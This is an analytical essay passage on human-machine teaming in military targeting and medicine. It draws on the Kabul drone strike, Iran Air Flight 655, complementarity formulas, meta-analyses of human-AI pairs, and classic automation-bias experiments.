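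The American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 killed ten civilians. Surveillance crews had followed a white car for hours, believing it was part of an Islamic State plot, but the driver worked for an aid organisation. The US Air Force's inspector general, who reviewed the strike that November, blamed errors in execution, breakdowns in communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. The inspector general also said that the video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, but that a viewer would have had to be looking for one to notice.

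Maven played no part in the strike. Kraus reports that a member of its team later claimed the ten civilians would have lived if the project had not been delayed in putting AI on drone camera feeds. Software that marks every person in a video might well have drawn attention to the child, which could have been enough to stop the strike. But the crews' first mistake was misjudging what the driver was doing. A classifier that correctly labelled the car, the man and the containers he was loading would not have corrected that mistake, and might have made the crews' false interpretation look better supported.

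Another Maven team member, who had witnessed a friendly-fire incident in 2011, told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken that shot and that "the machine can't be worse than a human". Maven's early record in Somalia shows that a machine can be worse. The narrower claim that software could have noticed a pattern people missed that day is more believable, but it concerns one incident and is made in hindsight.

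These cases can't be used to estimate how much civilian harm comes from misidentification overall. Official records are likely to understate the share, since they can count a false alarm as a success. Civilians also die when attackers identify the target correctly but don't notice who is nearby, or notice and judge the expected harm acceptable. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, from the American research organisation CNA, makes a related distinction between the duty not to direct attacks at civilians and the duty to take all feasible precautions to protect them. Better recognition of enemy vehicles helps mainly with the first duty, while software that finds civilians near a target would help with the second.

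### Iran Air Flight 655

The best-documented case of people misreading a machine's correct data occurred on 3 July 1988, when the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. The ship carried Aegis, a radar and weapons system that can track many aircraft at once. An Iranian Airbus bound for Dubai took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport the military also used. About seven minutes after the Vincennes first detected the airliner, two of the ship's missiles hit it, killing all 290 people on board.

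The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony and reports:

| | Data recorded by the ship | What crew members reported or recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude around the time of launch | About 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet in several accounts |
| Vertical movement | Climbing | Descending |
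| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Transponder signal | Mode III, code 6760 | Also Mode II, code 1100 |

A transponder replies to a radar signal with an identifying code. Civilian airliners reply in Mode III, which military aircraft can also use, while Mode II is military. The crew had intelligence that Iranian F-14 fighters were using Mode II with the code 1100, and an operator who saw that code reported a possible F-14. The operator had set the equipment to accept replies from around Bandar Abbas, and that setting did not move with the airliner. The operator may therefore have correctly read a reply from a military aircraft at the airfield but attributed it to the airliner.

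The mistake about altitude is stranger, because the crew's own repeated radio warnings to the aircraft had described it as climbing. Over about three minutes they gave its altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000, which matched the ship's data. Yet in the last minute or so before the launch, a petty officer kept reporting that the aircraft was descending. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed this on without checking the display in front of him, which would have shown a climb. The captain was concentrating on the gunboats, and the large screens he relied on could not show altitude in real time.

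Navy medical staff suggested that "scenario fulfillment" might explain the petty officer's reports. Someone who is sure an attack is under way may reject data that don't fit and misperceive the rest. The crew had reason to expect an attack because Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, intelligence had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July, and the ship was already in a battle.

*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a US Navy history, gives a different explanation. The Vincennes first tracked the airliner as number 4474. The system then switched to 4131, the number that another American ship, USS Sides, was using for the airliner, and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet that was descending far away. When the captain asked about 4474, someone gave him accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner. The official inquiry did not reach this conclusion, but its timeline is consistent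 with it. The timeline shows that an operator on the Vincennes briefly selected track 4474, which was then 110 nautical miles away and flying at 448 knots, very close to the speed the crew attributed to the airliner. If Cox is right, the sensors were accurate, but the system's reuse of a number helped cause the human error.

Senior officers disagreed about how much these mistakes mattered. In the inquiry's opinion, the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's system. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because the aircraft had come from an airfield that the military used, was flying towards the ship, did not answer warnings and could still have attacked even at 13,000 feet. His point is fair, since Aegis could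 not identify the type of aircraft and correct data would still have left the captain uncertain. But the data showed a steady climb and no military code, as one would expect from an airliner, and the captain had to decide without knowing this.

Flight 655 is good evidence that people can be wrong when a machine's data are right. Most targeting arrangements rely on people to catch a machine's mistakes, and Flight 655 does not show that they would. An automatic alert that the radar data contradicted the crew's reports of a descent might have saved the airliner, and Crowe recommended looking into a display that would show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. Such an alert would have had the machine monitor the people, as Fitts and colleagues advised.

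### Mistakes that people and machines share

A second opinion can lose most of its benefit when the analyst and the software make the same mistakes. In the earlier invented example, the software raised 49 false alarms among the 980 vehicles that were not targets. Suppose an analyst judging alone would mistake one in ten of those 980 for a target. If the analyst's mistakes are unrelated to the software's, about five of the 49 false alarms will get past the analyst. If the same shadows and tarpaulins fool both, the analyst might be wrong about six in ten of the 49, and about 29 will get through, even though the analyst's overall error rate is still one in ten.

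One common reason people and machines make the same mistakes is that they rely on the same sensor. If a drone's camera shows only the roof of a warehouse, neither the software nor any analyst, however rested and sceptical, can see the family inside. A sharper image wouldn't help much, but a different kind of sensor, longer observation or a person on the ground might.

People and machines can also make the same mistake when they rely on the same database. Suppose software links a phone to a suspected fighter because of an outdated record. If an analyst checks the link against that same record, the two will agree, but their agreement won't show that the link is correct. The American crew over Serbia in 1999 avoided hitting a church because the picture from their weapon came from a different source than the faulty coordinates. If they had only compared the coordinates with their written orders,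 the two would have matched and the crew would have missed the error.

Some deceptions, such as tape on a stop sign, fool the software in ways a person can correct. Others, such as a good inflatable launcher, may fool both, because their makers designed them to look real to people as well as cameras. Human mistakes can also enter the software through training. If the people who labelled the training images mistook decoys for launchers, the classifier will probably do the same, and an analyst with the same training as the labellers would have difficulty noticing the error.

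Combining many sources in one system could reduce these overlaps or hide them. According to CSIS, US Central Command's version of the Maven Smart System drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and it shows them on a single map instead of in separate systems. This makes it much easier to notice when radar and video disagree. But if three feeds repeat the same phone intercept, an analyst may count one piece of evidence three times, as Ramos may have done on the ridge.

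A second reviewer can therefore catch a momentary misreading, a trick that works only on software, or a label that is absurd in context. When the sensor's view has a gap, both reviewers trust a false record, or a decoy looks real to both, correcting the error requires information from another source, and that information has to reach whoever is deciding. In 1988, USS Sides had such information from its own radar, which showed the aircraft climbing gradually, and Cox writes that the ship's captain judged the aircraft to be a civilian airliner. The captain assumed that the Vincennes, with its more advanced radar, had better information, and did not pass the assessment on.

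## When a pair does better than its better member

In 1988 the captain of USS Sides correctly judged that Iran Air Flight 655 was not a threat, but USS Vincennes shot it down anyway. A human-machine pair can also fail when one member is right, because it does better than its better member only if it settles enough of their disagreements correctly.

A human-machine pair shows complementarity, which some researchers call synergy, when it outperforms both the person alone and the machine alone. This is a stricter test than whether software helps people, because an analyst may improve a great deal with software and still do worse than the software would alone.

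### A formula for disagreements

Suppose an analyst classifies vehicles as friend or enemy. The analyst forms a view, sees the machine's label, and then makes the final decision. Let b be the share of cases in which both are right, h the share in which only the analyst is right, and m the share in which only the machine is right. In the remaining cases both are wrong. The analyst alone is right in b + h of cases, and the machine alone in b + m.

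Assume for now that the analyst never changes an answer that the software agrees with. Two probabilities then determine the result:

- **s** is the probability that the person keeps a correct answer when the machine's advice is wrong.
- **q** is the probability that the person adopts the machine's advice when it is correct and their own answer was wrong.

team accuracy = b + hs + mq

The pair beats the machine if b + hs + mq is greater than b + m. Subtracting b and mq from both sides leaves:

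hs > m(1 − q)

In words, the person has to correct the machine's mistakes more often than they overrule it when it is right. The pair beats the person if b + hs + mq is greater than b + h, which simplifies to:

mq > h(1 − s)

Here the person has to adopt good advice more often than they give up a correct answer for bad advice. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) proved that a pair does better than its better member exactly when both conditions hold, provided that the pair keeps any answer the person and the machine agree on.

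Multiplying the two conditions together and cancelling h and m gives a simpler requirement, s + q > 1, which is necessary but not sufficient. Since 1 − q is the probability of keeping a wrong answer despite good advice, the pair can do better than its better member only if the person is more likely to keep their own answer when it is right than when it is wrong.

The table applies the formula to two invented sets of 1,000 cases. The person and the machine are equally accurate in both sets, but their mistakes overlap more in the second.

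| | Mostly different mistakes | Overlapping mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 700 | 780 |
| Only the person right | 100 | 20 |
| Only the machine right | 150 | 70 |
| Both wrong | 50 | 130 |
| **Person alone** | 800 | 800 |
| **Machine alone** | 850 | 850 |
| **Pair, s = 0.6 and q = 0.8** | 880 | 848 |
| **Pair, s = 0.2 and q = 0.8** | 840 | 840 |
| **Pair that settles every disagreement correctly** | 950 | 870 |

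In the first set, an analyst with s = 0.6 and q = 0.8 corrects 60 of the machine's mistakes and wrongly overrules it 30 times. The pair gets 880 right, 30 more than the machine alone. If s falls to 0.2, the analyst corrects only 20 mistakes, and the pair gets 840 right. That is 40 more than the analyst alone but 10 fewer than the machine alone, so an army that compared the pair only with unaided analysts would call it a success and miss the loss. With q at 0.8, the pair does better than the machine alone only if s is above 0.3.

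### How much overlap a pair can tolerate

The more the analyst's mistakes overlap with the machine's, the less the pair can improve on the machine alone. In the second set, even an analyst who settled every disagreement correctly would add only 20 correct answers to the machine's 850. The analyst with s = 0.6 and q = 0.8, who was clearly useful before, now corrects 12 mistakes and makes 14 new ones. With the same q, this analyst would need an s above 0.7 to improve on the machine alone.

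Accuracy figures alone can't show which column describes a real pair, and they are also a poor basis for settling disagreements between its members. Campagner and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Peng and colleagues that a rule for combining answers generally can't make a pair do better than its better member if the rule is based only on each member's overall accuracy. The rule has to use information about the individual case.

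When the person and the machine disagree, one obvious rule is to go with whichever is surer. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) conclude in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that if the two members' errors are too strongly correlated, no rule based on their answers and confidence levels can beat the better member, because the remaining disagreements are mostly cases in which both are close to guessing. The idea is convincing, but their simple formula for the limit on correlation applies only to people and machines that are barely better than chance, so an army couldn't use it to calculate the limit for a good classifier.

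*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds the effect of the machine's ability. In its model, the pair stops doing better than its better member once the AI becomes good enough, because people's mistakes in using its advice then do more harm than their own knowledge does good. If the person and the AI rely on much of the same information, there is also a lower limit on the AI's ability, below which its advice does more harm than good. More overlap raises the lower limit and reduces the upper one. If this is roughly right, a pair that is worth having this year may not be after a software update, as seems to have happened in chess.

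*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tested current models on forecasting questions and found that their errors generally did not meet the conditions for a gain. Prompting the models to make mistakes unlike people's helped little. Forecasting is very different from recognising vehicles, but the result is a reason not to assume that people's and machines' mistakes differ enough for a pair to do better.

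The ceiling depends on the assumption that answers stand once the person and the machine agree, but people sometimes reconsider them. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with AI teammates. The teams did better than either the people or the AI alone. When neither had the right answer at first, the teams still found it in 5.5% of cases. The organisers chose questions on which each side could make up for the other's weaknesses, which favours the pair. Trivia questions also have many possible answers for teammates to discuss. In a choice between friend and enemy, a pair can correct a shared mistake only by reversing a verdict that both support, and this will also spoil some correct verdicts. In one medical dataset that Campagner and colleagues analysed, doctors who initially agreed with the AI fixed 245 shared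 mistakes this way but spoiled 173 correct answers.

### Which mistakes the pair makes

Accuracy counts an attack on a bakery's truck and a failure to notice a launcher as one mistake each. Suppose 50 of 1,000 objects are hostile. The machine wrongly flags 5% of the 950 harmless objects and misses 20% of the hostile ones. The person, working alone, wrongly flags 10% and misses 15%. If their mistakes are unrelated, different ways of combining them give the following averages:

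| Who decides | False alarms | Misses | Share of approved objects that are hostile | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 47.5 | 10 | 46% | 94.3% |
| Person alone | 95 | 7.5 | 31% | 89.8% |
| Both must independently say "hostile" | 4.8 | 16 | 88% | 97.9% |
| Either may say "hostile" | 137.8 | 1.5 | 26% | 86.1% |
| Person approves 95% of the machine's flags, whatever they show | 45.1 | 12 | 46% | 94.3% |

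Requiring the person and the machine to agree independently removes nine in ten of the machine's false alarms, which is the strongest argument for having a person check. It also raises the misses from 10 to 16, because either one can now block a correct identification. Avoiding about 43 false alarms is worth six more misses unless a miss is more than seven times as bad as a false alarm. It would be hard to argue that a miss is that much worse when the targets are trucks in a town, but it might well be when they are missiles flying towards a ship. A navy could then reasonably prefer to fire if either the crew or the computer identifies a threat.

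The person in the last row refuses one flag in twenty at random. This prevents about two false alarms and loses two real targets, and the share of approved objects that are hostile stays at 46%. Yet the pair's accuracy is 94.29%, compared with 94.25% for the machine alone. By the usual definition this pair has achieved complementarity, and its records would show that a human had reviewed every target, although the person used no judgement. Accuracy rises only because more than half of the machine's flags are false, so refusing any flag is slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

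The figures for independent agreement are also the most fragile in the table, because they assume that the analyst and the machine make unrelated mistakes and that the machine's flag does not influence the analyst.

Medical studies show similar trade-offs. Damar and Yaman (2026), in *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, compared a commercial AI system with one emergency physician on the chest X-rays of 920 patients, using CT scans as the reference. The two made partly different errors. Combining their independent findings caught more of the real abnormalities but also produced more false alarms, as the "either" rule does in the table. A pair can in principle reduce both kinds of mistake if people use advice selectively. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pooled 23 studies and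 found that clinicians detected 79% of cancers with AI and 66% without it, and correctly cleared 87% of healthy cases with AI and 82% without it. But the difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant, and a comparison with unaided clinicians can't show whether the AI alone would have done better.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best starting point for judging how often pairs succeed. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expresses each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. A g of about 0.2 is conventionally a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

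On average, the pairs did worse than the better of their two members (g = −0.23) but much better than people alone (g = +0.64). Both results fit the formula, because a pair can easily meet the condition for beating the person while failing the one for beating the machine. The +0.64 may be somewhat too high, because the reviewers found signs that researchers tend to publish experiments in which AI helps people. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better member.

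The average conceals a large difference. Where people were better than the AI, the pairs beat both, with a g of +0.46. Where the AI was better, they fell short of it, with a g of −0.54. Two experiments by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, illustrate the contrast:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in images | 81% | 73% | 90% |
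| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

The AI in both experiments was a mock-up whose answers the researchers had fixed in advance. In the bird experiment, only participants who were also warned where the AI tended to fail, for example that it often confused two kinds of woodpecker, did significantly better than people without AI. On one pair of woodpecker species, participants who saw the AI's answers without warnings did worse than those who had no AI. Cabrera and colleagues also ran a third experiment, closer to targeting, in which people labelled satellite images of places such as glaciers and golf courses. People alone were right about 90% of the time, and adding the AI made no significant difference.

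Friend-or-enemy identification is a choice between two options, and pairs did worst on tasks of that kind, where g was −0.53, compared with −0.27 for decisions in general. For tasks involving images, however, g was +0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero. The review doesn't report a figure for two-way choices about images, so it is unclear which of the two figures is the better guide for friend-or-enemy identification.

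Among decision tasks scored by accuracy, 44% of the results favoured the pair over its better member, well above the 30% success rate that Guo and colleagues attribute to the same review. Comparing a pair with its better member is also slightly unfair to the pair. The benchmark was whichever party scored higher in that experiment, and where the two were close, some of that higher score will have been luck.

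Vaccaro and colleagues concede that where rare errors are extremely harmful, it may be right to keep people involved even if the AI is more accurate on average, provided that the people reduce those errors. This fits targeting well, since one strike on a school can outweigh many correct identifications of trucks. But the argument requires evidence that people do prevent such errors, which an average score can't provide.

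More than 95% of the systems in the review had a person make the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three of the 106 experiments divided subtasks between people and AI in advance, although this arrangement has the best theoretical support and is the one that Fitts's list and much military writing recommend. In one, physical therapists gave feedback on features of a patient's movement, which an AI then used to make an assessment. Together they reached 93% accuracy, against 75% for the therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. In another, software classified the images it was predicted to handle better than a person and passed the rest to people, which raised accuracy to 84%, from 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In the third, people edited summaries that an AI had drafted, and the results were worse than summaries people wrote by themselves. The average effect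 was +0.22, but three experiments are too few to show whether dividing subtasks helps, and the true effect could easily be negative.

### What later studies add

The AI systems in the 2024 review are now old, but results with newer ones have been similar so far. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating review by the same group, covers many studies of generative AI and finds that pairs outperform people alone by 0.53 and fall short of their better member by 0.35. That shortfall is a little larger than in 2024, but the ranges of uncertainty overlap. Only 171 of the results in the update included the AI working alone, compared with 1,955 that measured whether AI helped people, so most research in this field can't show whether the people helped the AI. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of clinicians who used language models,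 likewise found that the pair did not consistently outperform the AI alone.

The most encouraging recent result comes from medicine. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) used 2,133 written descriptions of patients and 40,762 diagnoses physicians had made from them. They gave the same descriptions to five language models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Each physician and each model produced a ranked list of diagnoses. A program then combined the lists by adding up points for each diagnosis. A diagnosis earned more points if it ranked near the top of a list and if the physician or model that produced the list had been accurate on other cases.

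Adding a single physician improved the results of every model, even though four of the five models were better than the average physician. In the 2024 review, pairs seldom did better than the machine alone when the machine was the stronger member. The physicians helped because they and the models made different mistakes. When a model failed to list the correct diagnosis, an individual physician listed it in 30% to 38% of cases, depending on the model, and most often put it first. Groups of several physicians and several models did better still.

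One limit on what the study implies for targeting is that no physician saw a model's answer and decided whether to accept it. A program combined independent judgements with weights based on past accuracy, so nobody could defer too much or too little. The study is strong evidence that human and AI judgements contain different information, but it provides little evidence about whether an analyst would make good use of a label on a screen.

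The other limitation is that the advantage holds particularly for open-ended questions rather than yes-or-no decisions, according to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, a summary from the institution that led the research. A patient may have any of tens of thousands of disorders, so physicians and models that are wrong usually name different ones, while those that are right name the same one. In a choice between friend and enemy, two wrong answers are always the same, so a shared mistake looks like confirmation. An army might recover part of the advantage by having the analyst and the software each name the type of vehicle before anyone asks whether it is hostile. If one says "rocket launcher" and the other "crane", at least one is wrong and the identification needs checking. This is only a guess from the medical result and would need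 its own test.

On questions with two possible answers, a pair can also do better than the machine alone when the machine is more accurate than the people. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), the AI was 87.7% accurate and groups of people deciding by majority vote were 80.6% accurate. Giving people only the 280 of 1,918 statements about which the AI was least confident raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, because people were right more often than the AI on those statements. The gain is small, and it depended on the AI's confidence being a fairly good guide to its accuracy. In Gor and colleagues' trivia tournaments, however, the AI's stated confidence was almost useless for deciding who was right when people and AI disagreed. A targeting classifier's confidence may also be a poor guide after an army moves it to unfamiliar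 terrain.

In the medical study and in Cabrera and colleagues' experiments, people and AI judged the same material. Analysts in a targeting cell may know things that the software doesn't, for example that a market opens on Thursdays or that a unit has just reported its position. This is a good reason to expect h to be larger in war than in these experiments, at least for analysts who have the time and access to use what they know.

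### Why pairs fall short of a better machine

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) points out that average scores can show that a pair did worse than its better member, but not why. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, as an explanation, that people who are better at a task are also better at judging advice about it. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone says that such people are probably better at "knowing when to trust the AI and when to trust the human."

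This may be true, but the formula suggests a simpler explanation. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) examined more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. When the AI contradicted a correct answer, people kept their answer 80% of the time (s = 0.80). When it correctly contradicted a wrong answer, they adopted its advice only 34% of the time (q = 0.34). The sum of s and q is 1.14, which means that people could tell good advice from bad, but only slightly.

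Only the person was right in 13% of cases and only the AI in 21%. The AI was right in 77% overall, so both were right in about 56%. The formula then gives the pair 56 + 13 × 0.80 + 21 × 0.34, or about 73.5%. That is better than the person alone, at about 69%, but worse than the AI, at 77%, like the average pair in the meta-analysis. Now suppose the person is the better one, with the 21% and 13% swapped, and behaves the same way. The pair scores about 77.2%, just above the person's 77%. People who mostly stick to their own answers will thus tend to do well with a worse machine and badly with a better one, even if they judge advice equally well in both cases. Since these are averages over very different tasks, the calculation shows only that sticking to one's own answers could produce the pattern. Greater skill at judging advice may still explain part of the gains where people were better.

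The seven medical datasets that Campagner and colleagues analysed support this reading. In each, doctors made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final one. The pairs achieved complementarity in the three datasets where the doctors were better than the AI, and failed in the four where the AI was better. The paper's counts suggest that doctors in those four overruled the AI too often, although the paper attributes the failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages doctors from correcting it. The doctors kept between 85% and 91% of their correct answers when the AI was wrong, but adopted its correct advice in only 16% to 41% of the cases where they needed it. With knee scans, for example, they rightly overruled the AI 202 times and wrongly overruled it 238 times.

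By contrast, endoscopists and an AI did better together than either did alone when assessing video clips of colorectal lesions. The doctors alone were right 77% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 80%. The doctors kept 64% of their correct answers when the AI's advice was wrong, and took its advice 77% of the time when it was right and they were not. These rates are close to the 0.6 and 0.8 in the invented example.

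Radiologists have also been reluctant to take good advice. In a randomised study that Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School described at a conference, an AI outperformed 78% of 227 radiologists at reading chest X-rays by a standard measure, but the radiologists did not improve on average when they had its help. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, which summarises the talk, they gave the AI's output too little weight.

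On this evidence, the main danger in pairing analysts with a good classifier would be that they trust it too little, whereas critics of military AI usually fear that they will trust it too much. But in all seven of Campagner and colleagues' datasets, doctors committed to a diagnosis before they saw the AI's, and people tend to defend an answer they have already given. A targeting analyst usually looks at a vehicle because the software has flagged it, often with a label attached, and may never form a separate opinion. That analyst's s could be far lower than 0.8. People can also get better at judging advice if they find out when they were wrong, and *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that experiments should test for such learning. Analysts, unlike chess players, may seldom get that feedback, and a long run of flags that seem correct may teach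 them to stop checking.

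## Why people stop checking machines

Suppose an analyst approves 99 correct recommendations from a targeting system. The hundredth mislabels a bakery's truck as a rocket launcher, and the analyst approves that one too. The argument for teaming assumes that the person will notice when the machine is wrong and act on it. The analyst's failure to do so could have several causes, and only some of them involve trusting the machine too much.

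### The hundredth recommendation

The analyst may have stopped opening the images because the earlier ones were all fine. Researchers call this automation complacency, which means monitoring a machine less closely because the operator assumes it is working well. Or the analyst may have opened the image, seen trays of bread beside the truck, and trusted the software's label anyway. That would be automation bias, which means giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves. The two often occur together, and some writers use "automation bias" for both.

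Approving the bakery's truck is a commission error, which means acting on a machine's wrong advice. An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no alert, as when an analyst passes over a real launcher on the screen because the software didn't flag it.

An analyst can also approve a wrong recommendation when their trust in the system is justified. A system that was wrong 3% of the time would make 99 correct recommendations in a row only about once in 20 tries (0.97^99 ≈ 0.05), so after such a run the analyst can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 3%. This assumes that conditions haven't changed and that somebody has confirmed the 99 were correct, but in practice the analyst may know only that nobody complained.

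How much to check depends on the harm a mistake would do, even when people have good reason to believe the machine is accurate. Someone sorting holiday photographs could reasonably ignore an error rate of 1%. At the same rate, an analyst who never checked would approve about one wrong strike in every hundred, and spending a few minutes on each image seems worthwhile to avoid that. But an analyst who studied the image carefully and still mistook the truck for a launcher was neither complacent nor biased.

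Some operators defer to a machine because a procedure tells them to. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes how F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from aircraft carriers, because the flight computer sets the angle of the aircraft more reliably than they can. Their manual says the pilot "should attempt to remain out of the loop" but should monitor the launch closely. This is a good rule, and a pilot who follows it isn't over-trusting the computer. If an army told its analysts to approve every label with a confidence above 90%, they would be following a bad rule, and most of the blame for the bakery's truck would belong to whoever wrote that rule.

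Finally, the analyst may have wanted to check but had only ten seconds. More scepticism wouldn't have given the analyst more time to load and check the image, but it could have led the analyst to refuse the strike, if refusing was a realistic option.

An approval log would look the same in all these cases, so automation bias is hard to count in a real war. Laboratory experiments can separate some of the causes because the researchers set the rules and time limits and know when the machine is wrong.

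### How checking lapses

Checking takes attention that people need for other work. An analyst who checks a machine's recommendations in a targeting cell may also be answering messages, following friendly units and writing reports. If the recommendations are nearly always right, the time spent checking them seems wasted, and the analyst gradually shifts it to whichever task is visibly falling behind.

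The machine's answer can also replace the search for evidence. Without software, an analyst has to look at the truck's shape, its shadow and the people around it before deciding what it is. Once a label is on the screen, the analyst only has to judge whether it looks wrong, and a quick glance may seem enough. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, two psychologists whose work in the 1990s shaped this field, described automation bias as a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that people use the machine's answer as a shortcut.

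People may also check less because they feel they share responsibility for the decision. The analyst assumes the software has already checked and the commander will check again, while the commander assumes the analyst has checked. Psychologists have found that people often put in less effort in a group than alone, which they call social loafing, and working with a computer may have a similar effect. This explanation is plausible, but there is less evidence for it than for the one about attention.

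Over time, people can lose the skill they need to catch errors. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009. Ice caused inconsistent speed readings, the autopilot shut off, and the crew then put the aircraft into a stall. Automation had made stalls rare, and the accident raised concern that pilots were losing the ability to handle them. A flurry of warnings also made it very hard for the crew to understand what was happening, so it is difficult to say how much lost skill contributed to the crash.

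### The classic experiments

The best-known experiment on complacency is in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), for which 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either about 56% or about 88%. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

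After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability caught about 33% of its failures, compared with 82% for those whose routine varied in reliability. In a second experiment, participants only had to monitor the routine, and they caught failures very efficiently whether or not its reliability varied. So the people in the first experiment could spot the failures, but their attention was elsewhere.

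In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied omission and commission errors. Eighty students used a basic flight simulator, half of them with a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, while the instruments were always right. When the computer failed to announce an event, the students who had it missed the event about 41% of the time, compared with about 3% for students who had only the instruments. When the instruments contradicted the computer's recommendation, students followed the computer about 65% of the time.

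Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) described these results as cause for alarm about cockpit design. They are striking because the correct information was in front of the students throughout. But the students weren't pilots, and no lives were at stake. The 65% also has no direct comparison, since the group without the computer never received a wrong recommendation. And the results concern only the moments when the aid failed, so an aid that fails rarely enough could still reduce total mistakes.

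The classic study closest to targeting is *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007). Eighteen participants had to decide quickly which friendly unit should attack which enemy target. Some versions of the software only organised the relevant information, while others recommended a choice, and the software was right either 60% or 80% of the time. When it was right, people decided faster than without it. When the 80% version was wrong, accuracy fell more if it had recommended a choice than if it had only organised the information. With the 60% version, both kinds of help reduced accuracy.

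This suggests that a targeting system should show both a label and the evidence for it, since a bare recommendation gives the analyst less basis for disagreeing. But eighteen people are too few to establish how large the effect is, and a system that is 80% accurate is wrong far more often than the one in the hundredth-recommendation example.

In 2010, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that attention plays a central part in both. Complacency appears mostly when people have several tasks at once. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not remove it. Automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, so adding a second reviewer may help less than an army would expect. They also concluded that training and instructions could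 not prevent automation bias. This may be too pessimistic, since Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, found that West Point cadets were better than the general public at judging an algorithm's advice.

In later medical research, Lyell and Coiera (2016) reviewed studies from several fields in *Automation Bias and Verification Complexity* and found that people can show automation bias even with only one task, if the machine's answer is hard enough to check. Telling from a blurred overhead image whether a truck carries rockets or drainpipes could easily be that hard. An army therefore can't assume that analysts will catch the machine's errors just because they have no other duties.

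*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch and colleagues, shows how strong the effect can be among professionals. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestions were correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When the suggestions were wrong, the inexperienced radiologists were right about 20% of the time and the very experienced about 45%. The study had no condition without suggestions, so harder images may explain some of the drop. Still, the result looks very different from those in the datasets where doctors mostly kept the diagnoses they had made before seeing the AI's. These radiologists, like most analysts who review flagged vehicles, saw the suggestion while they were still forming a view.

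### Why a machine's rare errors are hard to catch

Many writers argue that a more accurate machine makes people more biased towards it. Kahn and colleagues suggest the same in the West Point paper, citing Lyell and Coiera as reporting that people consistently made more bias errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

The claim that high accuracy makes people less watchful goes a little beyond the evidence, because the experiments compared steady accuracy with changing accuracy. In the 1993 experiment, the people with steady automation included some whose automated routine caught only 56% of malfunctions. The evidence better supports the claim that steady performance makes people less watchful.

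However, high accuracy itself probably makes people worse at catching errors. An analyst who finds a wrong label in one image in a thousand, rather than one in ten, doesn't get regular practice at spotting errors or regular reminders that the software is fallible. The prevalence effect also makes such rare errors easier to miss.

It doesn't follow that an army should prefer a worse machine. The following figures are invented:

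| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Share the analyst catches | Wrong recommendations approved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 20 |
| 30 | 20% | 24 |
| 10 | 20% | 8 |
| 100, after a move to unfamiliar terrain | 20% | 80 |

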